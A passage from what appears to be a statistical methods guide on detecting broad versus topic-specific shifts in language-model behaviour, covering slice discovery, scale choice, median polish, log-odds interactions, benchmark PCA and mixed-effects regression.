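There may be no correct number of clusters. *JE-IRT* (2025) grouped embeddings of exam questions into different numbers of clusters, from 37 to 87. Different random starts gave similar results, but at every setting the clusters had no clear gaps between them. So a clustering can be repeatable even when its boundaries are arbitrary. Ordinary confidence intervals do not cover the uncertainty that comes from choosing the clusters. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (Phelan and Campbell, 2025) studied whether reviewers describe beers from different parts of Canada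 differently. Its method first selects a set of words to define the topics, and the paper points out that all later inference is conditional on those words. A tester who relies on clusters should try several numbers of clusters and report whether the finding holds.

Another solution is to use several levels of detail at once. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the ability each test question requires, then repeatedly clusters these descriptions into a tree, from broad abilities down to narrow ones. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements correctly, but 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. *EvalTree* reports a weakness at one level only if the model also does badly in every sufficiently large branch directly below it. If a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic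 operations, it does not report "algebra" and instead checks the narrower branches. One could apply the same rule to the difference between two models, and call a shift broad only if it appears in all the branches.

Dividing problems by topic can be a mistake at any level of detail. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered a model's internal activity on mathematics problems. Only 83 of the 225 clusters had more than 70% of their problems sharing a topic label, and among competition-style problems only 1 in 86 did. The other clusters mostly grouped problems that the model approached in a similar way. If training damaged one approach, such as working through cases, the harm would be spread thinly over many topics and would look broad. However, 81.8% of the clusters matched a topic when they were built from the written reasoning instead. Both kinds of cluster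 depend on the model's response, so labelling each problem by the method in a reference solution would be safer for comparing models.

Even similar prompts can get very different scores. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) found that neighbouring prompts were only about 9% closer in score than random pairs when using ordinary embeddings, and about 13% closer when the embeddings also represented whether one prompt is a more specific version of another. A cluster's average score may therefore be close to the scores of only a few of its prompts.

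### Prompts in the wrong slice

Wrong labels usually make a narrow effect look broader than it is. Suppose a new model's refusals rise by 20 points on medical prompts and by 2 points on legal prompts, a gap of 18. The slices are the same size, and 15% of the prompts in each really belong in the other. The test will then show

medical: 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 2 = 17.3 points

legal: 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 points

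and the gap shrinks to 12.6 points. The average over the two slices is still 11, so nothing in the main effect gives the error away.

An error rate of 15% is realistic. The automatic classifier in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* assigned the right subject to 87% of questions in a validation set, though it did better at identifying the type of skill (97%) and whether a question was specific to a culture (99%). Labelling errors distort rare slices most. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are about elections and a classifier mislabels 5% of both the election prompts and the rest, the election slice will contain about 48 election prompts and 48 others, so a 40-point effect will look like one of about 20 points.

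Testers can estimate how much mislabelled prompts shrink the measured gap by checking a sample of labels from each slice by hand. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two slices' shares of misplaced prompts, so in the medical example, dividing 12.6 by 0.7 recovers 18. This works only if the misplaced prompts are typical of the slice they belong to. A classifier might miss the oddly worded medical questions, and those could be the ones that the new model refuses.

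Annotators may not need to check every example. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which examples an annotator should check, favouring those it was least certain about. For several slices of a dataset of toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels.

### When the slicing tool has an effect of its own

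Testers often use a language model to write matched prompts, and the way it writes can affect the results. Priest's experiment is unusual in measuring how much. It used 1,000 complaints about financial companies from a US government database. Two models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of age, education, social status and type of area, with instructions to preserve every fact. Jev, which gives a probability for each of three remedies (no action, a non-monetary action or money), then scored every rewrite with the remedies listed in all six possible orders, for a total of 432,000 scores.

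Because the design was crossed, Priest could work out why versions of the same complaint received different probabilities of a monetary remedy:

| Source of the differences | Share of variance within complaints |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appear with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Differences between the two rewriting models | 47% |
| Effects of one model's rewrite for one persona and complaint | 39% |
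| Order of the remedies and scoring noise | 12% |

A smaller study might have had one model write the young people's complaints and the other the old people's. Any general difference between the two models would then have looked like an effect of age, however many complaints the study included. Only the part of the 47% that varies from complaint to complaint would have averaged out. With only one rewriting model, the 39% could not have been separated from the persona effects. Even with two, Priest could not tell how much of the 39% was due to chance wording, because each model wrote only one version of each complaint per persona.

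Small persona effects would mean little if the systems barely responded to the content of the complaints. Priest therefore also changed facts that ought to matter, for example by adding a documented bank error. Across the three systems, the effect of these changes was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest difference between personas.

The rewrites were not perfectly matched, however. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 3.3% of them changed a fact in a way that could affect the remedy, GPT-5.2 judged that 11.7% did, and the two models agreed little on which ones. Excluding the suspect rewrites only lowered the rate at which GPT-4o-mini reached different monetary decisions on two versions of a complaint from 5.0% to 4.7%. Priest chose the variance analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers only one system, so the exact shares may not carry over to other tests. But analysts can take the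 same precaution in any test by having at least two tools each produce every slice and trusting the effects that appear with both. The same applies when translators or prompt writers produce the slices.

### Letting an algorithm find the slices

Testers may not think of the slice that matters. Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of examples on which a model does badly, and some compare two models directly.

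Slice Finder, the system in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, works with data whose features are already labelled. It tries single features first, then combinations, and prioritises large slices defined by few conditions. For each candidate, it compares the model's loss (a measure of its errors) inside the slice with the loss everywhere else. A *t*-test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain, and an effect size checks whether it is large relative to the spread of individual losses. In US census data, a model that predicted income had an average loss of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates. To compare two models, we can subtract the first model's loss from the second's and search for slices in the same way. A slice then stands out only if the shift inside it is larger than the shift outside, so the search looks for interactions.

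Most prompts and images do not come with useful features, so other methods cluster embeddings and use the model's errors to group similar examples that the model often gets wrong. Someone then has to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to avoid this step by using a model that predicts through human-named concepts, and it also offers a criterion for how many slices to report. But it requires a suitable list of concepts and training an extra model.

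Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) adapted the idea in *BehaviorBox* to compare two language models. For every word in a large collection of texts, they combined an embedding of the word in its context with the probability each model gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each word with a few of 3,000 learned features, and kept the features on which the two models clearly differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the features, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad names. The resulting features were very specific, such as the word "were" in "if you were". The method also found differences between models whose average performance on the texts was nearly identical. Because it uses the models' performance to form the groups, its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test on new text, as Tjuatja and Neubig suggest.

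Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such hypotheses tend to be right. They ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked random errors, on a model that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen students with experience of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of images and described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on the same type of object in general.

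Of the 136 hypotheses that could be checked, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. Convincing groups, in which at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. Of the hypotheses from these groups, 60% were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. Three people saw each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups they did not all give the same description.

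Johnson and colleagues think that the algorithms' preference for errors explains the misleading groups. An algorithm can pick out the photographs of trains in snow that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right, so this slice, too, depends on the model's answers. The group will look coherent even if the model does no worse in snow than elsewhere. The study covered one image model and two algorithms from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages may not apply to newer tools for language models. But any tool that selects errors can mislead people in this way.

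A more recent test with language models was also discouraging. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examined the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on samples from two public benchmarks. SliceLine, a faster relative of Slice Finder, found groups with error rates of 55–57% on one benchmark and 85–93% on the other. The researchers separately listed simple properties, such as question length, without looking at the errors they would use to test them. None of these properties passed their checks on either benchmark. In a related analysis, one property was associated with a 36-point difference in error rates in the half of the data used for the search, but only a 5-point difference in the other half. Differences typically shrink like this when one picks the most extreme of many candidates.

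These results do not show that the model's errors were random, because the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of that size, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A developer who has chosen one slice in advance needs about 170 new prompts inside it and 170 outside to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. This estimate assumes error rates of 55% and 40% and the usual 5% significance level.

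## Splitting a model-by-slice table by hand

Anyone with a table of averages can split a change in a model's behaviour into a broad part and a context-specific part by hand. The result depends on the table's units and on the kind of average you subtract, and a poor choice of either can make an ordinary topic look special.

Suppose a developer measures the average length of a chatbot's answers on four topics before and after a round of training. The numbers are invented, and each cell averages so many answers that we can ignore noise. Mixed-effects models handle noise better than hand calculation does.

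| Mean words per answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Medicine | 300 | 450 | +150 |
| Small talk | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Elections | 220 | 165 | −55 |
| Average | 200 | 258.75 | +58.75 |

### Subtracting averages in raw words

The usual method is double centring, which removes the average of every row and every column. We first subtract each topic's average over the two checkpoints. Coding averages 250 words, so its entries become −50 and +50. The entries for medicine become −75 and +75, those for small talk −20 and +20, and those for elections +27.5 and −27.5. The "before" column now averages −29.375 and the "after" column +29.375. Subtracting these averages leaves only the interaction:

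| Interaction in words | Before | After | After minus before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −20.625 | +20.625 | +41.25 |
| Medicine | −45.625 | +45.625 | +91.25 |
| Small talk | +9.375 | −9.375 | −18.75 |
| Elections | +56.875 | −56.875 | −113.75 |

With only two checkpoints, subtracting the average change from each topic's change gives the last column directly. For medicine, this is 150 − 58.75 = 91.25.

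Elections stand out most, but medicine comes a clear second. A developer who stopped here might search the medical training data for unusually long answers.

### The same table in logarithms

That search could easily waste time, because answers about medicine, coding and small talk all became 1.5 times as long. Medicine gained the most words only because its answers were already the longest. Election answers shrank to 0.75 times their previous length.

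To compare factors instead of words, we can take the natural logarithm of every cell and subtract as before, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so medicine changes by +0.405, the same as coding and small talk. Elections change by ln 0.75 = −0.288.

These are logarithms of average lengths. Averaging the logarithms of the individual lengths instead would give very long answers less influence. Two 300-word answers have the same average length as a 100-word answer and a 500-word answer, but averaging logarithms gives a typical length of 300 words for the first pair and 224 for the second. If training makes answer lengths more varied, the two methods will give different results.

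### How one odd topic distorts the others

The average change in the logarithms is (3 × 0.405 − 0.288) / 4 = 0.232. Subtracting it creates a new problem, which the median avoids:

| Change in log length | Change | Minus the mean (0.232) | Minus the median (0.405) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +0.405 | +0.173 | 0 |
| Medicine | +0.405 | +0.173 | 0 |
| Small talk | +0.405 | +0.173 | 0 |
| Elections | −0.288 | −0.520 | −0.693 |

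If we subtract the mean, answers on the three ordinary topics all seem to be 19% longer than expected. The election answers pull the average down, so every other topic is above it, and part of the election effect appears in the rest of the table. The estimate for the election effect itself is too small, at −0.520, or answers 41% shorter than expected.

The median change is 0.405, so subtracting it leaves the ordinary topics at zero and elections at −0.693, the natural logarithm of one half. If election answers had grown like the others, they would have reached 330 words, twice their actual length of 165.

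If one of *k* equally weighted slices departs from the rest by *d*, subtracting the mean gives every ordinary slice a false deviation of −*d*/*k* and shrinks the real one to *d*(1 − 1/*k*). With 20 topics instead of four, the false deviation would be only 0.035. In *Analysis of r × c Tables containing Outliers*, Farnsworth recommends first looking for outliers, then removing or neutralising them so they do not distort the rest of the analysis.

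### Median polish

Median polish, a method developed by the statistician John Tukey, limits the influence of outliers without requiring anyone to identify them first. It also works with more than two checkpoints. One subtracts each row's median from the entries in that row, then each column's median from what is left, and repeats both steps because subtracting the column medians can change the row medians. According to R Documentation's *Median Polish (Robust Two-way Decomposition) of a Matrix*, the version in the statistics language R stops when a round reduces the sum of the remaining entries' absolute values by less than 1%, or after ten rounds.

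In the logarithmic table, each row has two entries, so its median is their midpoint. Subtracting the midpoints leaves −0.203 and +0.203 for each ordinary topic, and +0.144 and −0.144 for elections. The column medians are then −0.203 and +0.203. Subtracting these leaves zeros everywhere except in the election row, which contains +0.347 and −0.347. The difference between them is the −0.693 found above.

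*Analyzing two-way tables* applies median polish to infant mortality rates from 1964 to 1966, split by four regions of the United States and by the father's education. The highest rate was 38.8 deaths per 1,000 births, among infants of southern fathers with the least schooling. Median polish puts this cell 10.9 deaths above the value predicted from region and education, and gives the South an effect of −0.35. Subtracting means instead puts the cell only 6.9 above the prediction and makes mortality appear generally higher in the South, with an effect of +1.5. Basford and Tukey (1995), in *Intercomparing residuals to find outliers in randomized blocks*, also used median polish to highlight unusual values in a type of experiment common in agriculture.

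Median polish works only if most slices behave alike. If small talk answers had also shrunk to 0.75 times their length, the topics would be split two against two, the median change would equal the mean, and all four topics would seem to deviate by 0.347. The median also doesn't correct a poor choice of units. In raw words, the median change is +70, and medicine is still 80 words above it.

Tukey had a separate check for the units. For each cell, one calculates a comparison value,

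model effect × slice effect / overall mean,

and plots the cell's leftover against it. If the points follow a line with slope *s*, *Analyzing two-way tables* suggests raising the data to the power 1 − *s*. By convention, a power of 0 means taking logarithms. When we double-centre coding, medicine and small talk on their own in raw words, their leftovers after training are +1.67, +26.67 and −28.33, and their comparison values are exactly the same. The slope is therefore 1, and the rule recommends logarithms. With elections included, the slope is about 2 and the rule recommends reciprocals, so it is best to set aside obvious outliers before using it.

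### Effects and sums of squares

The same calculation works for any number of models and slices. Let *ȳ*<sub>ij</sub> be the average for model *i* in slice *j*, and let a dot mark a subscript over which we have averaged. The effects are then

model effect: α<sub>i</sub> = *ȳ*<sub>i·</sub> − *ȳ*<sub>··</sub>

slice effect: β<sub>j</sub> = *ȳ*<sub>·j</sub> − *ȳ*<sub>··</sub>

interaction: γ<sub>ij</sub> = *ȳ*<sub>ij</sub> − *ȳ*<sub>i·</sub> − *ȳ*<sub>·j</sub> + *ȳ*<sub>··</sub>

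The model effects sum to zero, and so do the slice effects and the interactions in each row and column. Squaring each source's effects and adding them up shows how much that source contributes to the total variation. Hardin's *Two-Way ANOVA* gives the formulas in this table for *a* models, *b* slices and *n* answers in every cell. The last two columns apply them to the cell averages in the verbosity example.

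| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Share in raw words | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | *nb* Σ α<sub>i</sub>² | *a* − 1 | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Slices | *na* Σ β<sub>j</sub>² | *b* − 1 | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Interaction | *n* ΣΣ γ<sub>ij</sub>² | (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) | 11.9% | 8.5% |
| Noise | ΣΣΣ (*y*<sub>ijk</sub> − *ȳ*<sub>ij</sub>)² | *ab*(*n* − 1) | ignored | ignored |

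Most of the variation is between topics, which already differed before the training.

A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. If there is no interaction, the mean squares for interaction and noise have the same expected value, so an interaction-to-noise ratio well above 1 is evidence of an interaction. The ratio does not identify which slice is responsible. Leakage also affects these formulas, because they use means. On the log scale, elections contribute 75% of the interaction sum of squares, and the false deviations of the three ordinary topics contribute the other 25%.

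### Weighted and equal averages

The average change of 58.75 words gives the four topics equal weight. If 50% of the chatbot's traffic is about coding, 35% is small talk, 10% is about medicine and 5% is about elections, the traffic-weighted average change is 76.25 words.

Changing the weights also changes every deviation from the average. Medicine is 91.25 words above the equal-weight average but 73.75 above the traffic-weighted one. But the difference between two topics doesn't depend on the weights, so medicine gained 50 words more than coding whichever weights are used.

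An equal-weight average depends on how the tester divides the topics. If the tester splits coding into Python, JavaScript and SQL, and each changes by 100 words, the average change rises from 58.75 to 72.5 words. Pooling all the answers instead weights each topic by its number of prompts, which the tester may not notice. With 500 coding prompts and 50 on each of the other topics, the pooled average change would be 87.3 words.

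### What software calls the main effect

Many analysts leave these calculations to regression software, which may not report an average effect at all. Unless told otherwise, R picks one slice as the reference, usually the first in alphabetical order. The coefficient for training is then the change in that slice alone, and the interaction coefficients measure how far the other slices depart from it. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* calls this scheme treatment contrasts. It points out that centred schemes, in which the codes sum to zero, have advantages for testing interactions. In the verbosity example, the choice has a large effect on the coefficients:

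| Coefficients in log length | Reference: coding | Reference: elections | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ("main effect") | +0.405 | −0.288 | +0.232 |
| Training × coding | reference | +0.693 | +0.173 |
| Training × medicine | 0 | +0.693 | +0.173 |
| Training × small talk | 0 | +0.693 | +0.173 |
| Training × elections | −0.693 | reference | −0.520 |

All three versions describe the same data, and in each one a topic's change equals the main effect plus that topic's interaction. But someone who read only the second column of numbers would conclude that training generally shortens answers, with three exceptions. With coding as the reference, the coefficients match the median split, because coding is a typical topic. An analyst who doesn't know which topics are typical should use centred codes, or at least state the reference.

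### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

After the switch to logarithms, medicine no longer stood out, but elections still did. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains why some interactions disappear when the scale changes and others can't. Loftus imagines a memory experiment that tests people after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. The probability of recall falls further in the second condition, so a researcher concludes that people forget faster there. But the researcher wants to know about the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows exactly how this relates to the probability of recall. Loftus draws four plausible curves for the relationship. Two support the researcher's conclusion, a third makes forgetting equally fast in both conditions, and the fourth makes it slower in the second.

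If we know only that better information means better recall, the only interaction we can rely on is a crossover, in which the order of the results along one factor depends on the other factor. Training made coding answers longer and election answers shorter, so any scale that ranks longer answers above shorter ones will show a rise for coding and a fall for elections. Medical and coding answers both got longer, so whether one increased more than the other depends on the scale.

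A graph can hide a crossover. Medical answers are longer than election answers both before and after training, so if we draw one line for each topic, the lines do not cross. If we instead draw one line for "before" and one for "after", with the topics along the bottom, the lines cross. We therefore need to check both the order of the topics at each stage and the order of "before" and "after" within each topic.

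In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if a change of scale that preserves the order of the results can eliminate it. Their example is a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, although both are increases of 10 km/h.

They also looked at how often the problem arises in practice. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions and classified only four as non-removable. They had to judge 31 of the 66 by eye because the articles did not report enough tests. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they examined mentioned the issue.

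Many of the 66 were borderline cases, in which one factor seems to have no effect at one level of the other. A similar result for a chatbot would be that training lengthened medical answers but did not change the length of cooking answers. No change of scale can turn a true zero into a rise, but a test can rarely show that an effect is exactly zero, and a non-significant result does not show it.

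Larger tables can contain interactions that no change of scale can remove even though nothing crosses. Loftus gives an example that we can read as the refusal rates of three checkpoints on three topics:

| | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Checkpoint 1 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Refusals rise from each checkpoint to the next on every topic, and from A to B to C at every checkpoint. Suppose that on some scale each cell were the sum of a checkpoint effect and a topic effect. Since 70% is more than 65%, we would have

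checkpoint 3 + B > checkpoint 2 + C

and since 45% is more than 35%,

checkpoint 2 + A > checkpoint 1 + B.

If we add these two lines and cancel what appears on both sides, we get

checkpoint 3 + A > checkpoint 1 + C.

But the first of these cells is 50% and the second is 55%, so no such scale exists. Measurement theorists call this a failure of double cancellation. With real data, one would also have to check that noise did not cause the reversal.

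Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is always a proper scale to find, since a psychological process may itself depend on others, each with its own scale. They suggest trying several plausible scales and seeing whether the pattern persists, which is sensible for models too. In the verbosity example, logarithms give the simpler description, with one factor for three topics, but this does not prove that training multiplies lengths.

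### Rates near 0% and 100%

Refusals and errors have rates between 0% and 100%, which leaves little room for change near either end. Analysts often convert a rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose that training triples the odds of a refusal on every topic:

| Refusal rate | Before | After | Change in points | Ratio of rates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
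| Cooking | 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 | 3.0 | +1.10 |
| Medicine | 10% | 25% | +15 | 2.5 | +1.10 |
| Drugs | 50% | 75% | +25 | 1.5 | +1.10 |
| Weapons | 90% | 96.4% | +6.4 | 1.07 | +1.10 |

There is no interaction in log-odds. In percentage points, training seems to have changed refusals a lot on drugs and hardly at all on cooking. In ratios, refusals changed most on cooking and least on weapons.

Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton drew economists' attention to this problem in 2003. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, explain how to calculate the interaction in probabilities. Let *F* be the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, β<sub>0</sub> the log-odds for cooking before training, β<sub>1</sub> the effect of training, β<sub>2</sub> the difference between medicine and cooking, and β<sub>12</sub> their interaction in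 log-odds. Then

interaction in probability = *F*(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>12</sub>) − *F*(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>) − *F*(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>) + *F*(β<sub>0</sub>).

Here β<sub>12</sub> is zero, but the formula gives 25 − 0.3 − 10 + 0.1 = +14.8 points. The same calculation for weapons and drugs gives −18.6 points, so even the sign of the result can change while the coefficient stays the same. Ai and Norton reviewed 72 economics articles with interactions in such models and found that none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

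Whether to use probabilities or log-odds depends on the question. The research-methods blog Data Colada distinguishes mechanical interactions, which arise because the scale has limits, from conceptual ones, in which one factor actually changes the effect of another. In its example, a school texts parents when a student misses homework. If the question is whether the texts lead to more A grades, it matters that the best students would get an A anyway, so probabilities are the right scale. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are, that ceiling is a nuisance, and the log-odds coefficient is more informative. A developer who wants to predict how many more users will meet a refusal needs percentage points, while one who wants to know whether training made the model more cautious in general might prefer log-odds.

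Log-odds have a practical drawback for rare behaviours. If the developer tests 200 cooking prompts before training and 200 after, there is about a 45% chance of seeing no refusals in either test. The log-odds are then undefined, since zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add half a refusal and half a non-refusal to each count, but then a single refusal after training, against none before, triples the estimated odds. The same result is a rise of 0.5 percentage points, which looks negligible. Neither figure shows whether training affected refusals on cooking prompts. Partial pooling can dampen the swings in log-odds, but the only real remedy is to test more prompts.

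### When raw points are the right scale

Raw points are the right scale for measuring how many people a change affects. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week on each of two topics. After an update, its rate of harmful answers rises from 0.01% to 0.04% in small talk and from 1% to 2% in medicine. The rate quadruples in small talk and only doubles in medicine, but the update adds 300 harmful answers a week in small talk and 10,000 in medicine. If the developer can fix only one topic first, it should be medicine, unless the harms in small talk are much more serious.

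*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) makes the same argument about medical treatment. In one example, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. With 100 doses, doctors could cure three more people in the first group or five more in the second. The ratio of the two rates is higher in the first group, 2.5 against 2.25, so a doctor who relied on ratios would treat the wrong group.

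The choice of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. In data that VanderWeele and Knol take from a study of lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for people who only smoked, 0.67% for people who had only been exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for people with both risk factors. The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2.99 percentage points, but when effects are measured as risk ratios, it is only 0.78 times their product. Using odds ratios changes the 0.78 only to 0.80, because odds and probabilities are almost equal for rare outcomes.

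If two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact in differences, in ratios, or both. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that knowing an interaction exists on some scale is not very interesting, and recommend choosing the measure to suit the purpose. For a company that pays for computing by the word, the raw table of answer lengths is the useful one, and it shows that training raised the cost per answer most in medicine.

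### Interactions that share a pattern

In a larger table, several interactions may have a common cause. *Median Polish* analyses the normal daily high temperatures of five American cities in four months. After removing the effects of city and month, it finds that Atlanta is 7.25 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than expected in January and 7.5 cooler in July, while Minneapolis is 6.75 degrees cooler than expected in January and 3.5 warmer in July. These four interactions can be described more simply by saying that the seasons are milder in Atlanta and more extreme in Minneapolis.

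Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns in a table of models and benchmarks. It starts by subtracting each benchmark's average. It then gives each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible between models. This sum is the first component. The second component does the same with the variation that remains. The result approximates each score as

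benchmark average + (model's first component × benchmark's first weight) + (model's second component × benchmark's second weight).

If the first component's weights are all positive and similar, that component is close to the model's average across benchmarks, which is the model's main effect. The second component then describes an interaction that follows the same pattern in many cells.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this method to public test results, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and lie between 0.19 and 0.30, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

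To decide how many components to interpret, Epoch AI compared them with the components of random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The second component has positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights for VideoMME (−0.35), a test of video understanding, and for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). This first looked like a mix of agentic skill with weak vision and mathematics. Then a colleague of the post's author said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 lowest of all.

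Developers do not test every model on every benchmark, so the table had gaps. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores, converted the scores to log-odds and estimated each missing one from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. This is reasonable, but it makes models look more like their neighbours. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, filling the gaps could strengthen a family pattern that is weak in the real scores. For a fair comparison, the random data should have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

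The first component also has more than one possible explanation. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" reading, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The author considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

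Other evidence suggests caution about the deep reading. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models, which avoids the problem of scale because ranks stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. However, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will correlate highly almost regardless of what they measure, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an open-model leaderboard's results seemed to be a proxy for model size. Size may well improve many separate abilities at once, so a strong first component does not establish that there is only one ability.

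The same ambiguity affects a single round of training. If scores rise on every benchmark, the training may have improved one general ability, or it may have included separate data for each kind of task. The Epoch AI piece suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results still follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks would be unusual for it.

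## Fitting mixed-effects models

Splitting a table by hand works well when every cell has plenty of data, but it gives no margin of error and treats an average of ten answers the same as an average of a thousand. A mixed-effects model, which estimates some effects individually and treats others as draws from a distribution, addresses both problems. It also gives an idea of the results for untested prompts and topics. We call it a regression to avoid confusion with AI models.

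Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before and after a round of training, with the same 400 prompts on each of eight topics. The invented changes in its refusal rate, in percentage points, are:

| Cooking | Travel | Coding | History | Law | Elections | Medicine | Drugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +7 | +2 |

On each topic, the chatbot's decision flipped on about 9% of the prompts. The standard error of each change (the typical size of its chance error) is therefore about √(0.09 / 400), or 1.5 points. If the true rise in refusals were 2 points on every topic, the measured changes would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but it is 3.4. The variance of the measured changes is the variance of the true changes plus that of the chance errors, so the true changes must have a standard deviation of about √(3.4² − 1.5²), or 3 points.

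A mixed-effects regression uses the individual answers to estimate both the average change in refusals and its standard deviation across topics, even when some topics have far more answers than others. Both are needed to tell whether a shift is broad. If the true changes follow a normal distribution with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the shift is not broad, because refusals fell on about a quarter of topics. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they would have risen on almost all topics.

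### Building the regression in steps

The steps are easiest to follow with a continuous measure, such as the logarithm of answer length. The data should have one row per answer, with columns for the measure *y*, the prompt, the topic and the checkpoint. We code the checkpoint as *x* = −½ before training and *x* = +½ after it, so the coefficient of *x* is the average change in *y*. The code below uses lme4, a widely used R package.

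The simplest mixed-effects regression adds a random intercept for each prompt:

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x* + *P*<sub>0</sub> + ε

`lmer(y ~ x + (1 | prompt))`

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the overall average, β<sub>1</sub> is the main effect of training and ε is noise. *P*<sub>0</sub> is how much longer or shorter than average a prompt's answers are at both checkpoints. The regression treats these amounts as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates the distribution's variance. In the code, the 1 stands for an intercept and the bar means "for each".

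Prompts on the same topic also tend to get answers of similar length, so the next step gives each topic an intercept of its own:

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x* + *S*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>0</sub> + ε

`lmer(y ~ x + (1 | topic) + (1 | prompt))`

This regression still assumes that training has the same effect on every topic. To find context-specific effects, we need random slopes, which let the effect itself vary:

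*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + *S*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>0</sub> + (β<sub>1</sub> + *S*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>)*x* + ε

`lmer(y ~ x + (1 + x | topic) + (1 + x | prompt))`

*S*<sub>1</sub> is the interaction, the amount by which a topic's change differs from the average change. The standard deviation of *S*<sub>1</sub> corresponds to the 3 points in the refusal example. *P*<sub>1</sub> is the equivalent of *S*<sub>1</sub> for single prompts within a topic. The regression also estimates the correlation between intercepts and slopes, which shows whether topics with long answers changed more than others.

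*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference between intercepts and slopes with an imaginary test of two cat foods, in which seven cats eat 56 meals between them. The cats differ in how much they eat overall (intercepts) and in which recipe they prefer (slopes). A regression with only intercepts for each cat accounts for the differences in appetite, but it still treats a few cats' tastes as evidence about cats in general.

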